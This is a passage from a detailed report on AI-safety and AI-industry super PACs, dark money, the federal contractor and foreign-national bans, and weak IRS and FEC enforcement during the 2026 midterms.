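Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat. Fortune (2026) reported that super PACs favoring AI safeguards, including some outside the Public First network, spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Neither side spent much to elect Lasher, who told the AI companies on election night that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

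Defending Our Values divided its $7.9 million more evenly. It spent $1.5 million supporting Carlos De La Cruz in Texas, about $1 million supporting Representative Celeste Maloy in Utah, and roughly $260,000 to $960,000 supporting each of six other Republicans. In one Florida primary, it spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing Daniel Franzese.

The network has separate committees for each party, so it can make opposite appeals to different voters. Koltai found that both its super PACs and Leading the Future's ran advertisements that sounded friendly or hostile to Donald Trump, depending on the audience. The examples she describes don't mention AI, and the law doesn't require an advertisement to mention the issue its donors care about. A super PAC can also explicitly ask for votes without endangering its tax status.

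### DREAM NYC

Another super PAC, DREAM NYC, spent heavily on Bores. It wasn't part of the Public First network, but its money came from similar donors. Transformer reported that Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, had given $290,000 of the $402,510 the PAC raised through March. Dream NYC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists another $500,000 from him in May, as well as $200,000 from an OpenAI employee. In total, Ziegler gave about two-thirds of the $1.2 million that DREAM NYC raised through June 3. Dream NYC (2026) put its running total for the race at $1.67 million by June 10.

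A super PAC that supports only one candidate attracts suspicion because the candidate's friends and former staff often start such committees. DREAM NYC also shared a treasurer, Jorge Badillo, with Jobs and Democracy PAC and a Washington suite address with Public First PAC. These links are weak evidence of wrongdoing. Professional treasurers often serve several committees, and the two committees at that address had different private mailbox numbers, which suggests a mail service rather than a shared office. Even if all the super PACs had planned their advertising together, they would have broken the coordination rules only if Bores's campaign was involved.

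During the race, a group of TikTok and Instagram accounts appeared and posted in support of Bores. *Ai super pacs alex bores new york 12th district* (2026), a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev, reports that Politico asked DREAM NYC and Jobs and Democracy PAC whether they were behind the accounts. Politico found evidence pointing to a different super PAC, You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen had created to support Bores. The coordination rules might not cover such posts, because they generally apply to online messages only when someone pays to place them on another person's site or platform. No formal complaint that DREAM NYC coordinated with Bores appears to have become public by early December.

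### Anthropic's two gifts

When Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12, 2026, it wrote about public education and policy and did not mention any restriction on election work. Reporters assumed the money would help pay for campaigns. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) attributed $450,000 of spending for Bores to a committee "backed by Anthropic PBC." Bellan also treated the gift as money for the race and called Public First Action a PAC.

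In April, the AI news site Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic said it had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections." Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* noted that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier coverage. The mistaken coverage had probably helped the group, because politicians and other donors believed it could match its opponents in elections. Transformer wondered whether the group might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money.

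When Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, Anthropic had still given only $20 million, so other donors must have provided at least $60 million. Some of them may also have restricted their gifts, but $60 million was more than enough to cover the $24.3 million that went to super PACs.

The mistake persisted after Anthropic explained the restriction. In June, Fortune ran an Associated Press article, *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), whose headline said Anthropic had spent $10 million to rescue Bores. Leading the Future's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, made a similar accusation, telling the Associated Press in an article carried by Newsday that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send Bores to Congress. In September, Campaign Legal Center included Anthropic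 among the donors who had given over $180 million in what it called an open effort to elect sympathetic candidates.

People at Anthropic helped pay for Bores's advertisements. Anthropic employees gave the three Public First super PACs about $3.4 million of their own money, most of it shortly before his primary. The company's own $20 million did not directly pay for the advertisements if Public First Action kept to the restriction on the gift. The gift may still have helped indirectly, because a restricted gift raises the total used to calculate a group's limit on election spending.

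On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said that Public First Action could not spend either gift to "influence" a candidate's election at any level of government. In April the company had mentioned only federal elections. Public First Action's advertisement praised Senator Marsha Blackburn while she was running for governor of Tennessee. If it counted as election work, the April wording would have allowed Anthropic's money to pay for it, because a governor's race isn't a federal election, but the July wording would not. Under either wording, the group could use the money to campaign on a ballot measure about AI, since a ballot measure isn't a federal election and has no candidate.

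Anthropic may have described the same terms more fully in July, or it may have tightened the terms of the first gift after making it. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action appears to have published the gift agreements, so outsiders can't tell which. The terms that matter for the contractor ban are those the two sides had agreed to when Anthropic gave the money in February.

Neither statement defines "influence," which could be read narrowly or broadly. In an advertisement praising Representative Josh Gottheimer, Public First Action told viewers to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards" but didn't ask anyone to vote. Anthropic's money could have paid for the ad if the restriction covers only explicit appeals to elect or defeat a candidate, but that is less certain if the restriction follows the broader tax definition of campaign intervention.

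### The contractor ban

A company with a federal contract may not contribute to a federal candidate, party or political committee. The ban begins when the company starts negotiating the contract and lasts until it finishes the work or the negotiations end. It also covers indirect contributions, and nobody may knowingly ask a contractor to contribute. The ban is meant to stop officials from trading contracts for campaign money or pressuring companies that depend on contracts into contributing.

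The federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the ban on contributions by federal contractors in *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), but didn't decide whether the ban is constitutional for gifts to super PACs. The FEC applies the ban to those gifts. In 2017 the agency fined Suffolk Construction, a Boston builder with federal contracts, $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton.

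Anthropic had good reason to be careful because in July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. If a contractor gives unrestricted money to a 501(c)(4) that is about to fund super PACs, the FEC might conclude that the contractor has indirectly contributed to the super PACs. Election law defines a contribution as something given to influence a federal election, so a contractor's best protection is a binding restriction against using its money for that purpose. The federal ban on contractor contributions doesn't cover state and local elections, although states may have their own contractor rules. The April wording therefore matched what federal law required, and the July wording went further.

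The same rule applies to companies on the other side. Perplexity could lawfully give to Leading the Future only if it had no federal contract and was not negotiating one at the time. As more agencies buy AI services, fewer AI companies will be able to give to super PACs.

A contractor's executives and employees may still contribute their own money, even if the company's business depends entirely on the government. Amodei could therefore give $1 million to Public First PAC when Anthropic could not. A contractor may not reimburse employees for these contributions, because it would then be contributing under someone else's name.

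Individuals can be federal contractors too. If an AI safety researcher has a personal consulting contract with a federal agency to test models, she may not give even $50 to a congressional candidate until the contract ends. A colleague who does the same work but is employed by a contractor may give the candidate the full $3,500 and a super PAC any amount.

### AnthroPAC

A contractor may also sponsor a traditional PAC. On April 3, 2026, Anthropic registered one called AnthroPAC. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), the PAC planned to support candidates from both parties with voluntary contributions from employees, who may each give up to $5,000 a year. Anthropic may pay the PAC's running costs, but company money may not go to candidates.

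Unlike the Public First super PACs, AnthroPAC can give directly to a candidate and discuss the campaign with her, but it can give only small amounts. A new PAC may give a candidate $3,500 per election. The limit rises to $5,000 once the PAC has been registered for six months, has received money from more than 50 people and has given to at least five federal candidates, so AnthroPAC could not have qualified before October. Even at the higher limit, it could give a candidate only $10,000 for a primary and a general election together. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about 1,500 times that amount on Bores alone.

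### Donors from abroad

Foreign nationals may not contribute to any candidate, party or political committee in the United States, or pay for election advertisements. The ban covers state and local elections as well as federal ones. It applies to anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people who live and pay taxes in the country on temporary visas.

Two foreign citizens living temporarily in the United States challenged the ban on foreign nationals' election spending in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011). One of them, a Canadian lawyer working in New York, wanted to give to candidates and hand out flyers supporting President Obama. A federal court in Washington upheld the ban because the country may reserve participation in its self-government for citizens and permanent residents. But the court read the ban as allowing foreign nationals to speak about issues, as long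 as they don't expressly support or oppose a candidate. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion.

The ban on foreign nationals' contributions affects AI safety groups more than most, because several of the field's large donors live abroad and many of its researchers in the United States come from other countries. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, is Estonian. Unless he is also a US citizen or permanent resident, he may not give to a super PAC, though he may still fund a charity's research or a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying. The ban also prevents AI researchers on temporary work visas from giving any amount to a candidate or super PAC. It doesn't apply to green card holders, who may give unlimited amounts to super PACs.

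Many committees ask donors to confirm that they are eligible to give. The Americans First Initiative donation page, for instance, requires donors to declare that they are citizens or permanent residents, that they aren't federal contractors, and that the money is their own. Such a declaration helps a committee that accepts an illegal gift by mistake, but it doesn't excuse a committee that has reason to doubt the donor.

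A 501(c)(4) with foreign donors must take more care, since it may spend on both lobbying and elections. Suppose a group receives $3 million from a foreign donor in London and $2 million from Americans. It may use all $5 million for lobbying and research, but only the $2 million for elections. The safest method is to keep the American gifts in a separate account and pay super PACs only from that account. If the group keeps everything in one account and gives $500,000 to a super PAC, it may struggle to prove that none of the money came from London. Even with separate accounts, the London gift frees up American money for elections by paying for the group's other work.

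FEC regulations also bar foreign nationals from taking part in an organization's decisions about election spending, even if all the money is American. A British researcher on the group's board who doesn't have a green card, for example, may vote on its research budget and its position on an AI bill. She should leave the meeting before the board chooses which candidates to support or how much to give a super PAC, and the minutes should record that she left. Foreign donors may not direct those choices from outside the group either.

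Foreign donors have more freedom to fund ballot measure campaigns. In 2021 the FEC declined to apply the ban to foreign money in a campaign over a Montana mining initiative because the vote involved no candidate. Some states, including Ohio, have since passed their own bans on foreign money in ballot campaigns. An AI safety group with a foreign donor would have to check each state's law before using that donor's money to campaign for an initiative on AI.

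## Is the election money of AI safety groups "dark money"?

Most of the Public First network's election money is dark money in the usual sense. Campaign Legal Center applies the term to groups that spend money on elections without disclosing its source. Public First Action, which doesn't publish its donors, provided most of the money in the network's three super PACs. Most of the rest came from people whose names are public, such as Dario Amodei.

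Critics and reporters also use the label more loosely, for any 501(c)(4) that keeps its donors private. That would include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies but reported no campaign work in 2024. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action fit the label poorly, because the company announced them and barred their use in elections.

### Who has to name donors

| Recipient of the gift | Names donors to the FEC | Names donors to the IRS | Public can see the names |
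|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Everyone who gives more than $200 a year | Its FEC reports generally suffice | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) | Some donors, if it buys certain election advertisements | No, only the amounts of large gifts | Rarely |
| Public charity | Not normally, since it can't campaign | Large donors | No |
| Private foundation | Not normally, since it can't campaign | Large donors | Yes |

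Exempt organizations report large gifts to the IRS on Schedule B of Form 990. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, most may remove contributors' names before showing the return to the public, but private foundations may not. The IRS does release donors' names that appear in an application for exemption, so a new 501(c)(4) that applies for a letter confirming its status should be careful about whom it lists.

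Until a few years ago, a 501(c)(4) also had to give the IRS its large donors' names. Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) describes the regulation that ended this requirement. The group now reports only the amounts those donors gave, but it must keep the names and produce them if the IRS examines it. According to Steptoe's *Treasury and IRS Finalize Donor Disclosure Rollback*, the Treasury concluded that the IRS didn't need the names every year to administer the tax laws, and it cited the risks and burdens of collecting them.

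The FEC's disclosure rules for a 501(c)(4) depend on the kind of spending. If the group spends more than $250 in a year on independent expenditures, it must report them and name some of its donors. For decades, the FEC required groups to name only donors who had given to further the specific advertisement being reported. Hardly anyone gives that way, so groups could report millions of dollars in spending without naming any donors.

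Crossroads GPS, a conservative 501(c)(4), reported more than $6 million of independent expenditures in Ohio's 2012 Senate race without naming a single donor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018). A watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, complained to the FEC, whose commissioners split three to three. The watchdog then sued, and a federal judge struck down the FEC's disclosure rule in 2018. The appeals court in Washington upheld the ruling in 2020. As the FEC summarizes the decision, a group that makes independent expenditures must name everyone who gave it more than $200 in a year to influence federal elections, whether or not they had a specific advertisement in mind.

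A donor who gave for the group's general work may still go unnamed. The rules are looser for electioneering communications, which mention a candidate without asking for votes. An incorporated group that spends more than $10,000 a year on them must report the spending, but it must name only donors who gave at least $1,000 to further such advertisements. Public First Action files this kind of report, so it can tell the FEC what it spent on such an advertisement without revealing who paid.

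### How a donor's name disappears

Suppose an investor gives $2 million to a 501(c)(4) that works on AI policy and lets the group decide how to use the money. The group chooses to help a candidate for Congress.

1. The group gives $1 million to a super PAC. Because it has not bought an advertisement, it files nothing with the FEC.
2. The super PAC buys advertisements for the candidate and reports a $1 million contribution from the group, with the group's name and address.
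3. The next year, the group reports the investor's $2 million gift to the IRS without her name. Its Form 990 also lists the payment to the super PAC.

A voter who looks up the advertisement can trace the money to the group but not to the investor. Her name would be in the super PAC's reports if she had given it the $1 million directly. If the group had bought the advertisements itself, it might have had to name her, depending on why she gave.

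The court ruling against the FEC's old rule gave nonprofits more reason to route election money through a super PAC. In 2018, the Congressional Research Service listed this among the ways a nonprofit could stay active in elections while avoiding the new disclosure requirements. A complaint in the FEC's files quotes a legal memo that warned nonprofits they might have to name their donors if they bought election advertisements directly, and suggested that it "could be strategic" to use a super PAC instead.

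That complaint alleges that the nonprofits were illegal conduits. The law bars anyone from making a contribution in someone else's name. If the investor and the group agree that her $1 million will go to the super PAC, she is the true contributor, and the super PAC must not knowingly report the group in her place. In 2017 the FEC fined the American Conservative Union $350,000 for its role in passing $1.7 million from an anonymous donor to a super PAC in Missouri, according to the Washington Times (2023).

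A group with a large program of its own is less likely to be a conduit than one that exists only to pass money along. Public First Action runs issue advertisements and had raised several times as much as it gave to its super PACs, so the conduit theory is hard to apply to the group as a whole. The theory could still apply to a particular gift if the donor arranged for it to reach a super PAC. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know who the donors are or what they asked for.

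### The charge of hypocrisy

Public First Action faced questions about its funding from the start. Before Anthropic first gave to the group, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* warned that its structure could let federal contractors fund political activity. Co-founder Brad Carson would not promise the newspaper that the group would refuse money from Anthropic.

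The fullest criticism came in April 2026 from Transformer, a publication that covers AI safety closely and often sympathetically. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* began with the super PACs' first quarterly reports, which showed at least $5.5 million from Public First Action. Anthropic was the group's only known donor. If the group kept to the restriction on Anthropic's gift, the whole $5.5 million came from donors whose names are not public.

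Transformer found this hard to reconcile with the group's program. Public First Action's website listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, and the group wants the law to make AI companies disclose more about their most powerful models. Transformer also thought the secrecy was out of character for the effective altruism and AI safety communities, which prize candor. Several of the super PACs' named donors came from those communities. Transformer added that it knew of no other AI-related 501(c)(4) that was sending money to super PACs at the time.

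The article conceded that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. Disclosure by AI developers lets outsiders assess whether a model is dangerous, while disclosure by campaign donors helps prevent corruption and tells voters who is trying to persuade them. A person could consistently want developers to disclose and care little about whether donors do. But Transformer argued that both kinds of disclosure let the public check on people with power, and that Public First Action weakens its attacks on Leading the Future's honesty by concealing its own funding.

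The amounts have grown several times over since April. The group told Axios on June 30 that it had raised $20 million in the previous ten days, a period that included Alex Bores's defeat in New York. It attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. Axios's source said none of that money came from Anthropic, and the group didn't identify the donors.

### The defense

Public First Action has said little in its own defense. It told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was working to amplify the public's call for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy." He gave a reason for spending the money but not for withholding the donors' names.

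Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher and one of the network's named donors, told Transformer that paying for a super PAC through a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard." He is right. Campaign Legal Center's *Demanding Disclosure from Dark Money Nonprofits (Freedom Path v. IRS)* puts dark money in the 2024 election cycle at nearly $2 billion, a record. In November 2026, Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* quoted a New York Times report that at least $26 million had reached a cluster of Democratic super PACs through a nonprofit formed weeks earlier. A watchdog has filed a federal complaint about that nonprofit.

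Transformer did not accuse Public First Action of breaking the law, so saying that the practice is legal and common is a weaker defense than it would be against that accusation. An AI company that kept its safety tests secret could also truthfully say that no law required it to publish them and that its competitors did the same, but Public First Action would presumably not accept that defense.

Donors may also have reasons other than secrecy to use a 501(c)(4). Many of the people most worried about AI hold shares in AI companies, and they owe tax if they give appreciated shares to a super PAC but not if they give them to a 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(4) can also move money between lobbying and elections as circumstances change. These reasons explain why someone would give to Public First Action instead of Public First PAC, but not why the group won't name the donors who would agree to be named.

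The strongest reason to keep donors' names private is the risk of retaliation. A researcher at an AI company may not want her employer to know she is giving money to elect people who would regulate it, especially if the company's president is funding the other side. An investor may fear losing access to deals. A donor whose business depends on the government may fear officials who dislike the cause, and the Trump administration's investigations of nonprofits make that fear more understandable. Still, Amodei, several of his employees and a researcher at Google DeepMind gave large sums under their own names, and Public First Action doesn't appear to have published evidence of threats against its donors.

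### What the Supreme Court has protected

The constitutional argument for donor privacy begins with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama's attorney general had sued to expel the civil rights group from the state and demanded the names of its Alabama members. The NAACP showed that members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Alabama could not have the list, because people who fear reprisals may not join a group that must identify its members, and the state had no sufficient reason to demand the names.

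The Court extended this protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required every charity that raised money there to give the state attorney general a copy of its Schedule B, with the donors' names. The state promised to keep the forms confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three for all charities, including those whose donors had nothing to fear. California seldom used the names to police fraud, its stated reason for collecting them, and could have requested them when it opened an investigation.

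Both decisions help AI groups that do research or lobbying, but they help much less with elections, because neither case involved spending to elect or defeat candidates. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules for election advertisements, reasoning that voters can judge a message better when they know who paid for it.

A group can get an exemption from those rules by showing a reasonable probability that disclosure would expose its donors to threats, harassment or reprisals. The Socialist Workers Party won one in 1982 with evidence of firings, threatening calls and FBI surveillance. An AI safety group would need comparable evidence about its own donors, and a general worry about displeasing powerful companies would not be enough. Public First Action has not needed an exemption because the law already lets it withhold its donors' names.

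### What Leading the Future discloses

Leading the Future is more open about where its election money comes from. In its complaint of May 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026) was able to list almost all of the super PAC's funding from public reports:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm | $50 million |
| Marc Andreessen, its co-founder | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz, its co-founder | $25 million |
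| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 |

Citation Needed's *Networks* argues that Leading the Future still obscures the source of its funds by moving them through two other super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. This is true for voters who read only the small print at the end of an advertisement, but anyone who checks the FEC's website can trace the money from Think Big to Leading the Future and then to the Brockmans. The same search on the AI safety side usually ends at Public First Action.

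A donor's name doesn't always show whose interest the gift serves. The Brockmans give personally, which lets OpenAI maintain that it is staying out of the midterms. Transformer also reports that Perplexity's gift came through Perplex AI, a technically separate entity. Transformer describes Perplexity itself as a government contractor, a status that would bar it from contributing.

The network has its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which doesn't publish its donors either. Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Transformer thinks the group almost certainly has other donors. Build American AI built a mailing list largely through paid advertising and presented the list as evidence of grassroots support.

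WIRED reported in May 2026 that Build American AI also paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry on social media and to present Chinese AI as a threat. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, complained in its statement *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) that viewers weren't told who was paying. Posts that promote an industry and mention no candidate generally don't have to appear in any FEC report.

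The two networks therefore keep different things private. Public First Action conceals the original source of most of its super PACs' money, while Build American AI conceals who pays for a campaign to change public opinion. The latter matters less under election law because Build American AI had not been funding super PACs when Transformer compared the two in April. A 501(c)(4) that only argues about policy has a better claim to privacy, and Transformer accepts that there is arguably no vital need for the donors behind such work to be public. The same would apply to Public First Action if it did only issue advocacy.

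### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's super PACs are much less open about whom they pay. By late April 2026, Think Big had made 96.8 percent of its payments to one company, Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had made about 94 percent of its payments to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. According to Campaign Legal Center's complaint, both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025. Both list mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither has a website. Lantern's only known client is Think Big, and Summit Ridge's only known clients are American Mission and its Florida offshoot.

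By late October, the totals had grown to $21.3 million for Lantern and $17.4 million for Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept.

This arrangement hides payees but not donors. A political committee must report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, and the purpose of the payment. Normally it has to list only the firm it hired, not the firm's subcontractors. In a 1983 opinion, the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it didn't have to list its media firm's subcontractors. But that firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients.

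Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions. It also doubts that companies a few weeks old could have supplied polling, television advertising, direct mail and text messages by themselves. If the companies were only passing the money on, the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work.

The FEC has enforced this rule before. In 1996, the Senate candidate Woody Jenkins paid for a telephone bank through his campaign's media firm, which had no part in the calls. He didn't want his reports to show the real supplier, which had links to the white supremacist David Duke. His campaign later settled with the FEC.

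Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that vendors might want to stay out of Leading the Future's reports because opposing AI regulation is unpopular and because politicians press consultants to work for only one party, while this network supports both. The missing names also make illegal coordination harder to detect. One sign of it is that a candidate and a super PAC have hired the same consultant, which nobody can see if the reports name only Lantern.

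Leading the Future told WIRED that its tactics are legal. It has some support at the FEC, where three commissioners said in a similar case in 2022 that a committee must name a subcontractor only if the company in between was a mere conduit. Campaign Legal Center's evidence is circumstantial, since the public record doesn't show who owns or runs the two companies, but it is strong evidence that they aren't the kind of independent firms looking for customers that the 1983 opinion assumed. The FEC has lacked the quorum it needs to decide the complaint.

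### Does it matter who paid?

Viewers learn little about the backers' aims from the ads, which often don't mention AI. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. In those campaigns, Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA," while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs used similarly contrasting messages in Texas to support the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

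A viewer who wants to know why someone paid for such an advertisement has to look up the funder. For Public First's advertisements, the viewer can find the cause but generally not the individual donors. Their identities can matter to voters because donors sometimes have interests of their own. If an investor in one AI company made a large gift, for example, a voter might ask whether the rules the group favors would hurt that company's rivals. A defender of the group could say that voters only need to know the cause, since Public First Action openly campaigns for AI safeguards, and that a list of wealthy individuals would add little. That defense is less persuasive when donors have other interests that the cause doesn't make clear.

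Voters seem to care who is behind the advertisements. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the campaign. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher regulation, commissioned the poll, so the exact figure may not be reliable. The finding gives both networks a reason to leave AI out of their advertisements.

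Campaign Legal Center considers the difference between the two sides less important than what they have in common. Its September 2026 report describes "Big AI" as a small group of companies, executives and investors who profit from the technology and are paying to shape the rules for it. The group includes both Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, Anthropic's money is self-interested even when the company calls for regulation, because it has a great deal at stake in which regulations Congress chooses. Citation Needed similarly notes that critics suspect Anthropic of favoring policies that would help its business.

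The center is right that Anthropic has a commercial interest. But its total for the industry's effort to elect sympathetic candidates includes Anthropic's gifts, whose terms barred that use. Those gifts are not comparable to $50 million given directly to a super PAC. The center also overlooks the donors who paid for most of the Public First advertisements and who, unlike Anthropic, remain unknown to voters.

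### State laws that follow the money to its source

Some states require a 501(c)(4) to disclose donors whose names federal law lets it withhold. Arizona's voters approved the broadest of these laws, the Voters' Right to Know Act, in 2022. It applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on advertising in statewide campaigns, or more than $25,000 in other state and local campaigns. Such a group must name everyone who paid for more than $5,000 of the advertising with their own money, even if the money passed through other organizations first.

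Suppose a researcher gives $100,000 to a national AI policy group, which gives $80,000 to an Arizona nonprofit to advertise for a candidate for governor. The nonprofit must ask the national group where the money came from, and the national group has ten days to answer. If more than $5,000 of the researcher's money went into the advertisements, the nonprofit must report her name. Before a group covered by the law uses a donor's money this way, it must warn the donor and allow 21 days to opt out, so donors who want privacy can keep their money out of the campaign.

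Alaska voters adopted a similar rule in 2020. Anyone who gives more than $2,000 in a year to a group that spends independently on state candidates must report the "true source" of the money, meaning the person or business that earned or inherited it. A federal appeals court declined to block the rule in 2024.

California passed a donor disclosure law after an Arizona nonprofit put $11 million of other people's money into the state's 2012 ballot measure campaigns. A nonprofit that spends at least $50,000 in a year on California elections must generally register and report donors, and the state treats the most recent gifts as the first ones spent. The nonprofit can generally leave out donors who barred it from using their gifts in elections. The law covers ballot measures, so even a charity that campaigns for an AI safety ballot initiative may have to name donors whom the IRS would keep confidential.

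These laws don't cover congressional races, which fall under federal election law, so they would not have revealed who paid for the advertisements for Bores. Congress has considered a federal version, the DISCLOSE Act, repeatedly since 2010 without passing it. States also risk losing in court if their disclosure laws cover more than elections. In 2019, a federal judge struck down a New York law that required 501(c)(4) groups to name their donors when they spent money on messages about pending legislation. The law also required disclosure of the donors of some charities that supported those groups.

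## Who enforces these rules, and how large is the risk?

The IRS and the FEC are unlikely to act against an AI safety group that breaks the rules on election work. The IRS examines very few nonprofits for campaigning, and from spring 2025 through the 2026 midterms the FEC had too few members to penalize anyone. For a group that relies on grants, the larger risk is that a funder stops paying or a political opponent finds the violation before regulators do.

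### The IRS record

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the IRS had examined 226 exempt organizations for improper campaign work from 2010 through 2017. The United States had more than 1.5 million exempt organizations, so the IRS examined about one in 53,000 for such work each year.

Most groups that the IRS catches get a warning. After the 2004 election, the agency ran a special program to find improper campaign work by charities, mostly ones that someone had reported. By early 2006 it had closed 82 cases and found violations in 59 of them. It sent written warnings to 55 charities, charged one the excise tax, and proposed to revoke the exemptions of three, or about one violator in 20.

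Enforcement has probably weakened since then. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported that the agency lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025. Hamill (2026) writes in *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?* that the IRS "is not litigating Johnson Amendment cases."

Reporters have found violations without the IRS's help. *Congressional Investigations*, a tracker kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes a 2025 New York Times investigation that identified at least 53 charities that had endorsed candidates or raised money for them. Two House committee chairmen cited the investigation in April 2026 when they asked the IRS what it was doing about the problem. Outsiders can't easily check what the IRS is doing, because tax law keeps its examinations confidential.

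A charity must also state on its annual Form 990 whether it took part in a campaign for or against a candidate, and an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury. An officer who knows that the charity endorsed a candidate in its newsletter must disclose the endorsement or sign a false return.

### The FEC without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs four members to issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions. It lost its quorum in spring 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. Another Republican left five months later to run for Congress. That left two Democrats in charge during an election cycle projected to be the most expensive on record, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day*.

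Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. The staff still published campaign finance reports and flagged missing data and excessive contributions. Without a quorum, however, the commission couldn't open investigations or give official answers to new legal questions, such as how tightly a contractor must restrict a gift to a 501(c)(4).

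The Senate was due to vote on December 7, 2026, on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the FEC back to four members. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a statement the reform group released before the vote, urged the commission to clear its backlog. That could be difficult because the FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, so its two Democrats and two Republicans would all have to agree.

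Violations committed during the gap in enforcement can still be penalized later. If a violation occurs in June 2026, the FEC can generally seek a penalty until June 2031, and it may have different members by then. The Justice Department can prosecute knowing and willful violations without waiting for the FEC.

Private groups can also go to court. If the FEC leaves a complaint undecided for 120 days, whoever filed it can sue the agency. If a judge finds the delay unlawful and the FEC still doesn't act within 30 days, the filer can sue the accused group directly. A commission without a quorum can't take the action a judge orders, so a long period without one may make direct suits more likely.

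### Why a violation can still be expensive

Suppose an AI charity spends $2 million a year, gets $1.6 million of that from two foundations, and has enough savings to run for four months. Its newsletter endorses a state senator who wrote an AI safety bill. The endorsement cost nothing, so the excise tax would be trivial, and the IRS would probably never notice.

One of the foundations notices and holds back an $800,000 payment while its lawyers investigate. Grant agreements commonly forbid campaign work with the foundation's money and require the charity to keep its tax exemption. If the review takes six months, the charity may have to lay off staff even if the foundation eventually pays and the IRS never opens a case.

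Auditors can raise the problem too. If the charity is audited annually, the auditor will normally ask its managers about violations of the law and consider whether the exemption would survive an IRS examination. If that is seriously in doubt, the accounts may need a note explaining why. Foundations often read a charity's accounts before renewing a grant, so they may learn about the endorsement from the audit.

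Revocation would be much worse. The IRS can make it retroactive to the year of the violation, which could leave the charity owing income tax for several years. Past donors usually keep their deductions if they gave before the IRS announced the revocation, but foundations would have to supervise any new grants closely, and many would prefer to fund another group. Fighting the IRS in court could take years, and a charity with four months of savings might close before its case was heard.

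### Federal pressure on nonprofits

The enforcement figures show that the IRS mostly leaves nonprofits alone, but they are a poor guide to what happens if senior officials decide to pursue particular groups.

In September 2025, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. According to Steptoe, he directed the IRS to make sure that no exempt organization was "directly or indirectly financing political violence or domestic terrorism" and to refer suspects to the Justice Department. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration wanted to install Trump allies in the IRS's criminal division so that it could pursue left-leaning groups and Democratic donors.

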